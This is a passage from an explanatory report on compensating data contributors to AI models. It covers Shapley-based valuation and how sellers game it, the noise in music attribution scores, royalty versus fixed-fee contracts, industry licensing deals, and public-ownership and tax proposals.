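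A second choice is how to treat negative values. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient data from 22 British health centers for predicting colon cancer, and the data from Nottingham had a clearly negative value. Across all the centers, older patients were more likely to develop the disease, but in Nottingham the healthy and diagnosed patients didn't differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that this unusual pattern made the model's predictions worse. The patients had supplied accurate records, so it would make no sense to charge them. Negative values are also common. Wang, Mittal and colleagues found them for about 16% of the Pile, a public text collection that its makers had already filtered several times.

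Suppose a payer has $10 to divide among three people whose values are $8, $4 and −$2. If the payer sets the negative value to zero, the other two values total $12 and must be scaled down to $6.67 and $3.33, so those two people bear the cost of the third person's data. The payer could instead add $2 to everyone's value before dividing the fund, which gives $6.25, $3.75 and $0. The second person gets more under this rule, but the axioms can't be used to choose between the two rules because both violate them. Vincent, Li and colleagues simulated a cruder scheme that pays everyone above the median twice as much as everyone else. Under this scheme, nobody gets a negative payment, and a measurement error can't reduce a payment by more than half.

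A third choice is the baseline, which is the value of a model trained on none of the contributors' data. On a test with two equally common answers, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that this should count as worth nothing. For a language model, the baseline could be an untrained network or an existing model that the new data improves. Suppose B's data is in the public domain, and the payer includes it in the baseline instead of treating B as a contributor. The baseline is then $6, A adds nothing to it, and A's payment falls from $3 to zero.

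The Shapley value gives a contributor's effect when joining first as much weight as their effect when joining last, but a language model trained on one person's posts would produce gibberish. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proposes padding small datasets to a minimum size with uninformative data, such as real examples with their labels shuffled. This makes the calculation possible, but someone has to choose the minimum size and the filler, and both affect the payments.

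### Registering the same data twice

In the example with A, B and C, if A registered the same data under a second name, the payer would see three identical datasets and split the $6 equally among them. A would get $2 for each name, so A's total would rise from $3 to $4 and B's would fall to $2. With five names, A would get $5 and B $1. The model would be no better, and C would still get $4.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that when data has diminishing returns and a duplicate adds nothing, copying your own data once never lowers your total Shapley value and often raises it. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) found the same effect in an experiment with handwritten digits. One party supplied images of 0 and 8, and the other supplied images of 2 and 8. The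 second party then registered up to four more copies of its images. Its combined value rose with each copy, while the other party's fell. Replacing accuracy with a different measure of value removed the gain.

Other rules resist duplication but leave money unpaid. One of them, from Agarwal and colleagues, reduces a contributor's Shapley value according to how similar their data is to everyone else's. With the strength of penalty they recommend, each other identical dataset halves the payment. Applied to the example, the rules compare as follows:

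| Rule | A's pay, one name | A's pay, two names | B's pay afterwards | Left unpaid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $3 | $4 | $2 | $0 |
| Banzhaf | $3 | $3 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Shapley with similarity penalty | $1.50 | $1 | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| Leave-one-out | $0 | $0 | $0 | $6 |

Han and colleagues prove that one extra copy never changes the copier's total under the Banzhaf value. A third name would lower A's pay to $2.25. But if the payer scales the Banzhaf values up to distribute the whole $10, A gets about $3.53 with two names, so A again profits from duplication.

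Agarwal and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid this conflict as long as sellers are anonymous, because the payer can't tell A using two names from two honest people with the same data. A rule that always pays out the full amount has to treat the three names as three people, which rewards A for the extra name. To remove that reward, the rule must pay less for overlapping data in general, which penalizes honest people like B.

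The similarity penalty also makes sabotage possible. Without B, A would get $6. A rival who copied A's data would cut that to $1.50 and collect $1.50 for the copy.

Verified identities would let a payer combine everything registered by one person, which would end duplication under false names. They wouldn't stop B from copying A's work and registering it under B's own name. To deal with such copies, the payer needs a provenance record of who had the data first, or must remove duplicates before calculating anything. Neither method works well if B paraphrases A's work.

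### Splitting a company

A contributor can increase its pay without copying anything by dividing its data among several companies it owns. Suppose any one of three albums makes a music model worth $6, any two make it worth $9, and all three make it worth $10. A record label owns two albums and a singer owns the third. If the payer treats the label as one participant, the label adds $9 when it joins first and $4 when it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average, $6.50, and the singer's is $3.50. If the label transfers each album to a separate company it owns, the three participants contribute equally and get $3.33 each. The label's total rises to $6.67, and the singer gets about $0.17 less.

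Lee and colleagues, who call this a shell company attack, tested it on an image generator. They trained the generator on 30 logo images from each of four brands, then divided the credit for new logos among the brands. When they split the Google and Sprite collections into two parts each, both brands' shares rose, and each brand then earned more than Vodafone for images made with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone".

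Lee and colleagues' remedy is to calculate a value for each record and pay each group the sum of its records' values. The label's two albums would then earn $6.67 whether one company owned them or two. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies their group versions of the four axioms and also keeps a group's payment the same however the other contributors organize themselves. They also provide a faster way to estimate the values. But valuing each record still requires much of the computation that valuing a few large groups would avoid, and it doesn't prevent copying. They describe protection against both copying and splitting as an open problem.

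### Altering data to raise its score

Other attacks target the attribution method itself. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies a scheme in which a developer buys data repeatedly and pays a fixed amount for the records with the highest influence on each test example. An attacker who takes part in a later round makes small changes to real data before submitting it, without access to the developer's training data, scores or model parameters.

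In the first attack, the attacker knows roughly what kind of data the developer uses and how the developer trains its model. The attacker builds imitation models, works out which small changes to its own data would increase that data's influence on them, and submits the altered data. In the second attack, the attacker only needs to query the developer's current model. It changes each record until the model predicts it badly, because many attribution methods give high scores to unusual records. In tests on image classification and text generation, the attacks nearly doubled the attacker's pay in the least successful case and raised it more than sixfold in the most successful. The changes to the images were too small for a person to notice.

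A feedback worker could exploit the same weakness with even less skill. Labels that contradict the reward model tend to get large scores, so a worker paid by the size of her labels' influence could earn more by choosing the answers she expected her colleagues to reject.

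## Choosing between fixed fees and royalties when scores are noisy

After choosing a valuation rule, a payer must decide how much of each payment should depend on the scores it produces. A royalty rises and falls with a contributor's score, so errors in the score also distort the contributor's income. A fixed fee avoids this because it doesn't depend on the score. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out which form of payment suits generative music and tests whether current scores are accurate enough for royalties. The unit of payment in the paper is a whole catalog, which might belong to an independent artist or a record label.

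### How closely a score tracks a contribution

Zhang and colleagues judge a score by its informativeness, which is the slope of a catalog's true contribution on its measured one:

I = Cov(â, a*) / Var(â)

Here a* is the catalog's true contribution to the platform's outputs, defined by how they would change without the catalog, and â is the score an attribution method gives the catalog.

Suppose a catalog truly accounts for 6%, 4%, 6% and 4% of a platform's revenue over four months, but its scores are 7%, 5%, 5% and 3%. The scores are one point too high in the first two months and one point too low in the last two. When the score is two points higher, the true contribution is on average only one point higher, so the informativeness is 0.5. Informativeness is 1 for perfect scores and 0 for pure noise.

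If the errors are random and average out to zero, informativeness depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of the true contribution divided by the variance of the errors:

I = SNR / (1 + SNR)

In the example both variances are 1, so the SNR is 1 and the formula again gives 0.5.

Some errors don't affect how informative a score is. If the catalog's score were always exactly two points too high, the slope would still be 1, but a payer who trusted it would overpay every month.

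### The benchmark royalty rate

In this framework, a contract consists of a fixed fee f and a royalty rate ρ. With platform revenue π, the contributor receives

f + ρ · â · π

If the platform earns $1 million a month, the catalog's share based on the scores above is $70,000, $50,000, $50,000 and $30,000 in the four months. A 25% royalty on those amounts would pay $17,500, $12,500, $12,500 and $7,500 on top of the fee. The royalty is the same in the second and third months, although the catalog's true contribution was worth $20,000 more in the third.

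How much this matters to a contributor depends on their risk aversion, α. Zhang and colleagues assume that a contributor values a contract at its average payment minus α/2 times the variance of the payments. An artist who needs the money for rent would have a higher α than a label with thousands of recordings.

Write v for the revenue credited to the catalog, â · π. The benchmark rate is the value of ρ that maximizes

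ρ · Cov(v, a*π) − (α/2) · ρ² · Var(v)

The first term is larger when payments follow the catalog's true contribution, and the second is the cost of the risk. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so ρ = Cov(v, a*π) / (α · Var(v)). If revenue is independent of the scores, this simplifies to

ρ* = I / α

with any result below 0 set to 0 and any result above 1 set to 1.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Informativeness | Royalty rate, α = 1 | Royalty rate, α = 2 |
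|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| No noise | 1 | 100% | 50% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even perfect scores justify a rate of only 50%, because the true contribution also varies from month to month.

The exact percentages depend on a judgment about how much weight to give the match between pay and contribution. The formula uses a weight of 1, and a weight of 2 would double every rate, up to the limit of 100%. The formula is therefore better for comparing catalogs than for setting the percentage in a contract.

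### Why a platform would choose a fixed fee anyway

A platform that cared only about profit would set the royalty at zero, however accurate its scores. Suppose an artist would accept a guaranteed $1,000 a month. If part of her pay fluctuates, she will want a higher average, say $1,050, to make up for the risk. The platform gets the same music either way, so it saves an average of $50 a month by guaranteeing the $1,000. Zhang and colleagues prove this for their model and conclude that a royalty needs another justification, such as a regulator who wants pay to follow contribution.

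Royalties might also be justified because they encourage artists to make music that is more useful to the model. In an extension of the framework, artists choose how much effort to put in, and the scores are right on average. With a risk aversion of 2, the best royalty rate is about 98%, compared with at most 38% under the benchmark formula for the same three example artists. The 98% figure assumes the cost of risk is only about 2% of the cost of effort, as the framework measures them. If the two costs were equal, the same equation would give 62%. The argument applies only to future recordings, since artists can't put more effort into albums they have already released.

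The framework is less helpful on how large a fixed fee should be. The platform's most profitable fee is the lowest one an artist would accept, which depends on what she could earn without the deal. Zhang and colleagues assume that these earnings shrink as AI music competes with hers, so the platform can pay her less as it damages her income more. A label that controls an irreplaceable catalog can bargain for more, but in their model bargaining raises the fee and leaves the royalty rate unchanged.

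### Measuring the noise in music models

To measure informativeness, Zhang and colleagues needed the true contributions, so they retrained models. They fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, an open model that generates audio, on 475 Creative Commons tracks by 22 artists. They then fine-tuned it 22 more times, leaving out a different artist each time, and had the full model generate 200 clips. They defined an artist's true contribution to a clip as how much worse the model trained without that artist predicted the clip than the full model did. Leaving out an artist made the prediction worse in 97.6% of the 4,400 comparisons.

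They compared these true contributions with scores from influence functions using EK-FAC and from D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for models of this kind.

| | EK-FAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the true contributions | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Average ordinary correlation with the true contributions | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Median change in score per unit of true contribution, ignoring sign | 7,966 | 5.25 |
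| Catalogs whose scores moved in the wrong direction | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Catalogs with a signal-to-noise ratio above 0.1 | 11 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Catalogs with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1 | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The two methods were about equal in rank correlation, but a typical EK-FAC score changed over a thousand times as much as a D-TRAK score for the same change in true contribution. A royalty contract written for one method would therefore make no sense with the other.

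Dividing all of a method's scores by one number wouldn't fix this, because the right number differs between catalogs and is negative for some. Without a correction, artists whose catalogs have a negative number would earn less for the clips they contributed more to. To find the right number for a catalog, a platform has to retrain the model without that catalog. It can then measure the catalog's contribution to any clip by comparing the original and retrained models' predictions, so it no longer needs the score.

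By Zhang and colleagues' standard, at most one of the 22 catalogs had scores accurate enough for a contract based mainly on royalties. That catalog, from a classical artist with 31 tracks, qualified only with D-TRAK and a risk aversion of 1 or less. With EK-FAC, the same artist's scores moved in the wrong direction. The median catalog had an SNR of about 0.05, which corresponds to the 2.4% rate in the earlier table.

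They also estimated that current methods provide about 10% of the benefit of perfect attribution. Getting half of the benefit would take a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times as high, which would make a typical catalog's signal at least as strong as its noise. If the errors were independent, a platform could achieve this by averaging 25 to 40 separate measurements, but averaging doesn't remove errors that a method makes every time.

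A second experiment used music written as notes. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on melodies and harmonies by 100 commercial artists, repeated the fine-tuning with each artist left out in turn, and generated 500 pieces per model. Neither LoGra nor TRAK gave any artist scores accurate enough for a royalty, and typical signal-to-noise ratios were about a tenth of what a royalty would require. LoGra was clearly better than TRAK. The two methods' scores differed in scale by a factor of about ten trillion.

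These experiments are small, and the estimates for individual artists are imprecise. With 200 clips, most artists' scores had no statistically clear correlation with their true contributions. Since the researchers trained only one model without each artist, some of the apparent noise in the scores may be random variation between training runs. They also compared scores clip by clip, whereas a royalty would depend on monthly totals, in which some errors might cancel. But a commercial model trained on thousands of catalogs would probably depend less on each one, making contributions harder to detect. The true contributions varied more for larger catalogs, which should make those contributions easier to measure, so better attribution might help large labels before it helps independent artists.

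Competition between platforms may not improve the scores much. In Zhang and colleagues' model, an artist licenses to only one platform and chooses the one with the most accurate attribution for their catalog. A platform in second place gains nothing from improving its scores until it overtakes the leader, so it may not try. But the model fits current practice poorly, because most of the data licenses that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined are non-exclusive.

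### Smoothing the scores

A royalty also gives contributors a reason to tamper with their scores, even if they can't raise the average. Suppose the owner of the catalog in the example can edit its scores before the platform sees them, and reports 6%, 5%, 5% and 4% instead of 7%, 5%, 5% and 3%. Her royalties still total $50,000, but the variance of her payments falls by three quarters. She now bears much less risk but still receives the compensation for risk included in her fixed fee.

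Zhang and colleagues call this score smoothing. They prove that any contract combining a fixed fee with a positive royalty on the score leaves contributors an incentive to do it. Penalties and monitoring can discourage a contributor from inflating her average score, since that costs the platform money. Smoothing leaves the average unchanged, so an auditor would have to notice that the scores vary too little. The researchers calculate that with 50 reports, a statistical test would detect a 30% reduction in the spread at least 95% of the time. At one report a month, collecting 50 would take more than four years.

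One remedy is to keep contributors away from the calculation, but a platform that runs it alone has a motive to understate scores and pay less. Artists usually can't check the result because they don't have the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore want someone other than the contributor to oversee the scores, such as an auditor, a collecting society (which licenses music and distributes the proceeds to its members) or a body appointed by a regulator. They also want platforms to tell artists how informative their scores are. An artist who overestimates how accurate her scores are may put in effort that the royalty won't repay, and one who underestimates it may leave.

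### The case for paying by contribution

Some researchers want to pay by contribution despite the noise. *Position: Enabling Fair Revenue Sharing for Data Providers in GenAI Systems*, written for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that one-time licenses and blanket agreements don't align the interests of AI developers and creators. It says developers should instead pay people according to their measurable contribution to each model output, which would give contributors a continuing reason to make and share good data.

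In an example from Gengrui Zhang's slides for the paper *GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers*, a user generates $10 in revenue, and a provider whose influence on the output is 20% receives $2. Revenue would include subscriptions and advertising, and providers would be able to audit the payments. The developer could manage the accounts alone, share the databases with providers, or hand the process to a decentralized network.

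The example doesn't specify how much of the revenue the developer keeps, and it treats the 20% as known. To address the noise, the slides call for research on faster estimates of the most influential records, methods that cover every stage of training, shared benchmarks and standard ways to verify the results. They don't propose what to pay if the estimates remain poor.

The case against one-time fees is stronger than the case for attribution. Contributors who agree to a lump sum before a product succeeds get no share of the success, but a fixed percentage of revenue would give them one without any attribution scores. The journalists at Le Monde receive such a percentage. In *Computational Copyright* (2023), Deng, Jiang and colleagues also criticized one-time music licenses for failing to provide recurring income, and proposed royalties based on attribution. Four of them later worked on *What's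 a Credit Worth?*, which found that current scores are too noisy for almost every catalog tested.

In *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026), the law firm Venable argues for using imperfect scores, noting that music royalties already rely on samples, proxies, reporting thresholds and negotiated rules. Venable says that attribution need only be "fit-for-purpose" and that a one-time buyout can't remain the default for AI music.

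This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty, but influence scores have problems that samples of radio broadcasts don't. Everyone agrees on what it means for a station to play a song, and a larger sample gives a more accurate count. People still disagree about what influence scores should measure, and EK-FAC gave more than a quarter of the catalogs scores that moved in the wrong direction. A payer could therefore adopt Venable's standard and still reject current attribution methods.

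Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) consider current attribution estimates too uncertain. In *Attribution-by-design*, they propose redesigning music generators to record the works used while generating a piece, so nobody would have to infer those works afterwards from the model's parameters.

### Attribution in commercial music licenses

Several companies already sell attribution to the music industry, but they mean different things by it. According to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*, Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse promise to track influence within the model. LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide instead divide money according to how much each rights holder contributed to the dataset, which requires only a record of whose work is in the dataset and how much of it.

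STIM, a Swedish collecting society, has published the clearest account of how it would use such scores. In September 2025 it licensed music to Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose users generate songs, on behalf of a reported 100,000 artists (Desmarais, 2025). Sureel was to trace each generated song to the works that influenced it. The launch announcement, which CISAC published as *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, said this would make revenues "auditable in real time".

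In its FAQ, STIM is more cautious and calls attribution "relatively new and untested". STIM divides the money for training equally among all the works in the license. It plans to divide the money from generated songs by each work's influence on them, but where attribution isn't reliable, it will divide the money based on how the AI service used the works in its training data. For now, licensees submit monthly attribution reports so that STIM can evaluate the technology. RouteNote, a music distributor, describes the first phase as a pilot with a limited number of works.

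This arrangement is close to what Zhang and colleagues' results support, because songwriters get some money that doesn't depend on scores, and STIM can stop using the scores if they prove unreliable. In their framework, though, equal payments may drive away artists with distinctive styles, who tend to have better alternatives and are the hardest to replace.

STIM hasn't published a standard for deciding when attribution is reliable. Under STIM's *License for AI services*, a licensee must use an approved provider and report which recordings and works influenced its output, and to what extent. Neither the license summary nor the FAQ includes an error rate, a test against retrained models or a definition of influence. Without these, a songwriter who receives a statement can check whether the payment was calculated correctly from the scores, but not whether the scores are accurate.

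Music Business Worldwide reported at the launch that the license also requires "neutral, third-party attribution technology". In June 2026, Warner Music Group (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Sureel. Warner owns a very large music catalog, so it has a financial interest in how much influence that catalog appears to have. It says Sureel will remain a standalone platform, according to RTTNews' *Warner Music Group To Buy Sureel AI*. That may be enough to prevent interference, but songwriters at other companies now have good reason to want an outside audit. Warner describes Sureel's method as creating "AI DNA" for each work by breaking it into parts and tracing how models use them. This doesn't make clear whether a score estimates a causal effect or a resemblance.

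The Canadian collecting society SOCAN approved Musical AI as an attribution partner in July 2026. ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) describes a system in which creators opt in and Musical AI estimates how much each source influenced a generated track. Its reports could then be used to calculate royalties. The headline of Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) refers to payment as a later step.

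The head of the South Korean startup Neutune told Pyo (2026, *Korean startup targets 'legal AI music' via copyright tracking*) that attribution technology is ready and that consent and licensing are the unsolved problems. Neutune sells this technology, so independent tests would be more persuasive. The claim is easier to believe for its remix service, because a remix starts from a known recording. Tracing a new song to thousands of recordings in the training data is much harder.

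Other deals go ahead while the payment terms are still unclear. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (November 2026) reported that the AI company Sonilo had licensed training music from the distributor Symphonic. The deal promises to compensate artists, but questions remain about royalties, consent and creative control.

### Payment for articles used in answers

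Publishers' contributions are easier to measure when an AI service such as ProRata's looks up their articles to write an answer, because the service can log what it retrieves. It could estimate what one article added by answering the question again without that article, which would take seconds instead of a training run. It would still need a rule for dividing the credit when several newspapers report the same fact.

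Even with a log, publishers may receive little money or be unable to verify their payments. *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Google pilot in which small and midsize sites receive payments worth less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue, while one early participant earns more than $1 million a year. Rijo asks what determines the payments and who can check them.

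Large publishers can often avoid the question by negotiating a fee. Rijo's *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (2026) covers direct deals worth up to $50 million a year, which go mostly to the largest groups. At the low end, a site might receive a tenth of a cent per page, so it would need a million paid uses to earn $1,000. Collective licensing may help smaller publishers. The Internet Licensing Collective offers publishers payment for content used in AI search, and Yahoo became its first licensee in November 2026 (Guaglione, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*, 2026).

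### What public data deals have paid contributors

Most data deals don't attempt attribution. Only six of the 73 public deals that Jia and colleagues collected mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data. Among those six, the only publicly reported payment to contributors is $2,500. The deals with disclosed values total $677.3 million, so documented payments to contributors are less than $4 per million dollars of disclosed deal value.

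The real share is probably higher, because the other five revenue-sharing deals have no public figures, and the value of 57 of the 73 deals is undisclosed. But the large disclosed payments went mainly to companies that had collected other people's work. Reddit, for example, had earned $203 million from data licenses by early 2024 and paid nothing to the users who wrote the posts.

Fixed fees protect contributors from noisy scores, but not from low prices. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that independent music sells for €0.30 to €2 per track as training data. At those prices, a license for the classical artist's 31 tracks would cost about €9 to €62.

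## Paying groups or the public without tracing individuals

A payer who gives up on scoring individuals can still pay contributors as groups or pay the public as a whole. This table lists proposals for doing so, ordered from the least attribution required to the most.

| Proposal | What the payer must know | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Public ownership of AI companies | Nothing about the training data | Everyone in the country |
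| Tax on companies that depend on data | A rough sign of dependence, such as the number of users | The public |
| Bargaining by data coalitions | Whose data each coalition controls | Members of the coalition |
| Payment by training mixture | Each source's share of the training data, and how much additional data improves the model | Groups of contributors |
| Tax that documentation reduces | How much the documented sources contributed to the model's abilities | The public, and suppliers of licensed data |
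| Shares in the model for data producers | How much each contributor added | Individual contributors |

### The origin of data dividends

Data dividends grew out of the argument that supplying data is labor. During the 2010s, computer scientist Jaron Lanier and economist Glen Weyl, among others, argued that people who post and search online are doing work that earns companies money, and that free services don't compensate them adequately. In February 2019, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told legislators that consumers should share in the wealth their data creates. He asked his staff to develop a "data dividend" but didn't say how to calculate one.

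In a 2021 report, Nicholas Vincent and colleagues recommended that, as a simple first step, the government tax companies that depend on data and spend the money on public goods. They advised against trying to pay people individually for data they had already given away. A later simulation by Vincent and Hecht supports that advice, because technical choices greatly changed how concentrated the payments were.

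It is hard to say how large a dividend could be. Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026) estimate in *The Missing Value of Data* that the total value of data is about 1.5% of GDP. For the United States, with a GDP of roughly $30 trillion and 340 million people, that is about $1,300 per person, and a dividend would presumably pay out only part of it. But they infer the amount of data from how well companies forecast their revenue, so the estimate may be a poor guide to the value of text that trains chatbots.

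Small payments could also make privacy worse if people have to give up their data to receive them. Tunguz (2026), in *The Ads Model for Prompts Vertically Integrates AI*, reports that Meta already offers such a trade through two price lists for its Muse Spark 1.3 model. A customer who sends the model a million tokens and gets a million back pays $5.50 to keep them private, or 30 cents if Meta may train on them. This discount gives people with little money the most reason to give up their privacy, and the customer may be a software company trading away its users' conversations. An equal dividend for everyone avoids this problem because people who refuse to share data still get paid.

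### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would give the public a 50% stake in each of the leading AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business, so that only the AI business was taxed. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the stock's average value on dividends for the public and on needs such as education, health care and housing.

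Sanders estimated the first dividends at about $1,000 per person. *A Share of the Rent* (Cellini, 2026) reports that his office values the fund at about $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, which would cover $1,000 for everyone in the country but leave almost nothing for the other programs. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from the companies' dividends. If the companies paid private shareholders the same amount per share, they would need to distribute $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

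The bill has not become law. Roll Call considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and Sanders will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. It may also face a court challenge. A congressional report warned of constitutional problems with the stock transfer, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

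AI companies have suggested smaller public stakes. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth from AI. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion, if other leading developers did the same. That would be about $125 per American, and a fund spending 5% of it a year would spend about $6 per person. Cellini found no reports of progress on the idea between July and late October.

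Anthropic has come closer to an actual transfer, though it would keep control of the shares. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay specific groups of people directly. It is a wholly owned Anthropic company, and Cellini points out that, unlike a private foundation, it has no duty to pay out 5% of its assets each year. Anthropic gives AI's effect on workers as an example of what the fund could address. Such a payment would compensate people for disruption, whether or not their data had trained a model.

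Pro-market critics object to Sanders's plan because the government would have votes in private companies. Sanders wants those votes so that the board can stop decisions that would harm the public, such as those causing widespread job loss. The disagreement is partly about whether political appointees would use this power better than the present owners. Since the president would choose the board, supporters of the plan have to be comfortable with any future president choosing it.

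Many supporters of public ownership also worry about it. *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* grew out of a discussion held by RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that Weyl founded. Participants largely agreed that society should share in AI's profits, but they feared that special interests would capture a large fund and that people might stop objecting to harmful uses of AI once it paid them. They also saw a mismatch in paying a national dividend for something that people all over the world helped to build. For example, a novelist in Lagos whose books trained an American model would get nothing from Sanders's fund, while an American who had never written anything online would get $1,000.

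The fund could hand out the shares themselves, but RadicalxChange advises against it because when Russia gave citizens stakes in state enterprises in the 1990s, well-connected buyers quickly bought them up cheaply. In October 2026, Elon Musk pledged one SpaceX share, worth about $146, to every American child. President Trump said government accounts would hold the shares, and those accounts generally lock up their holdings for years, which would probably prevent a quick sale. Cellini cites a calculation that the whole gift would reduce Musk's voting power of 82% by about a tenth of a percentage point.

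RadicalxChange also considers a way to collect money without a one-time seizure of stock. A developer would name a price for its model and pay a recurring fee based on that price. The government, or another approved operator, could take over the model at the named price, so a developer that named a low price to reduce its fee would risk losing the model. Taiwan used a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977. The danger for AI is that the operator willing to pay the most may have the most profitable use for the model, which the public may not want, so the public would have to restrict permitted uses first.

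### Taxing something easy to measure

A tax needs only a rough measure of how much each company owes. The 2021 report suggested the number of users, since a company with many users probably gets a lot of value from their data. User counts are fairly easy to verify, but they can be misleading. A messaging service might have a billion users and train on none of their messages, while a startup with few customers might train on much of the public web.

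*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the harm AI does to creators with its use of energy and water. Unlike electricity use, the amount of creative work a system uses and its effect on thousands of scattered creators are hard to measure. The paper therefore suggests taxing an activity that is easier to measure, and offering credits or exemptions to companies that pay creators or disclose their sources. The proceeds could support creators or fund the regulators who oversee data.

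Economists worry that taxes on capital, computing or automation would discourage investment and slow the spread of useful technology. A one-time stock tax seems less likely to do this because it falls on companies that investors have already paid for, though investors who have seen the government take half of one company might expect it to take half of the next. The size of these effects depends heavily on the design of the tax and can't be determined through attribution.

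### Bargaining as a coalition

A data coalition can have leverage that none of its members has alone. In the earlier example of ten people who each posted the same poem, one person has nothing to bargain with because the model can learn the poem from the other nine copies, but all ten together can withhold it. They negotiate the price, so they only have to show which copies they control.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) recommends that trusted organizations negotiate for large groups of people who produce information. These organizations could bargain over pay, limits on how developers use the data, and what developers must report. A contributor who objects to military uses of her writing, for example, could get limits on those uses, which no royalty formula would give her.

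US antitrust law discourages rights holders from bargaining as a group. Independent sellers who agree on a price are normally guilty of price fixing, even if they are freelance writers selling to one of the largest companies in the world. RadicalxChange wants an explicit exemption to let qualifying groups of rights holders bargain jointly with big AI developers, with binding arbitration if talks fail. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 gave farmers a similar exemption. It lets them market their products through cooperatives, but also lets the secretary of agriculture act against a cooperative that raises prices unduly.

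Joint bargaining has some support in Washington. In its National AI Legislative Framework, the Trump administration urges Congress to let rights holders negotiate together without breaking antitrust law. An earlier bill, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, would have given news publishers a similar right to negotiate jointly with large platforms. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it more than once, but the full Senate never voted on it.

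An exemption would let contributors organize, but they still couldn't withhold work a developer already has. If courts decide that training is fair use, meaning copyright law permits it without a license, a developer could ignore a coalition and keep using its existing copy of the web. Arbitration would help only if the law required the developer to take part. Coalitions would have more leverage over new work, such as future news articles.

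The exemption could also help sellers who are already powerful. Three major record labels bargaining together could raise prices for small AI companies without passing much of the money on to musicians. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the exemption to groups of small contributors or by requiring coalitions to pay their members a minimum share.

Each coalition also has to divide its income. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models two creators, H and L, who sell their own work and can also supply data to an AI platform. If H's data adds three times as much to the AI's quality as L's, and the creators' share of AI revenue is $100, an equal split gives each of them $50, while a split by quality gives H $75 and L $25. In the case the paper analyzes, the choice between these rules doesn't change the creators' total income or the platform's profit.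 Under both rules, both creators supply their data and L's direct sales are all lost to competition from the AI.

Whether to sell at all may therefore matter more to L than how to divide the money. Payment encourages creators to supply data that improves a product competing with them. A creator deciding alone may reason that the developer will get similar data elsewhere, so refusing would only lose her the payment. A coalition can refuse for everyone, which threatens the developer much more and is also why it draws antitrust scrutiny.

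### Paying by the training mixture

A more formal way to pay groups uses numbers that developers already produce. In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, Weyl and Castro Fernandez propose dividing money according to the data mixture, the proportions in which a developer combines its sources. They treat the extra weight a developer gives journalism over social media comments, for example, as a measure of how much more valuable journalism is. Scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data and computing, would determine how much money there is to divide. They look for reasonable estimates for whole categories because they accept that existing methods for valuing individual records are impractical.

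Suppose a 1% increase in data would raise a model's value by 0.3%, and a 1% increase in computing would raise it by 0.7%. By a standard argument in economics, data's share of the value would then be 30%. If the model earns $100 million, the contributors' fund is $30 million. If the data is 60% web pages, 30% books and 10% code, the fund pays $18 million for the web pages, $9 million for the books and $3 million for the code.

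To judge whether those shares are fair, one has to know how developers choose a mixture. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual method. Developers train small and medium-sized models on many different mixtures and fit a formula fᵢ(h) that predicts the loss on held-out text from source i. Here h is the list of shares h₁, h₂ and so on, which add up to 1. They then choose the shares that minimize

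Σ wᵢ fᵢ(h)

where wᵢ is how much the developer cares about performance on text like source i.

If the developer finds the true minimum, shifting a little weight between books and code can't improve the result, so the last token from each source must be worth the same to the developer. This gives the method some economic logic, since every bushel of wheat in a market also sells for one price, based on what the last bushel is worth to buyers.

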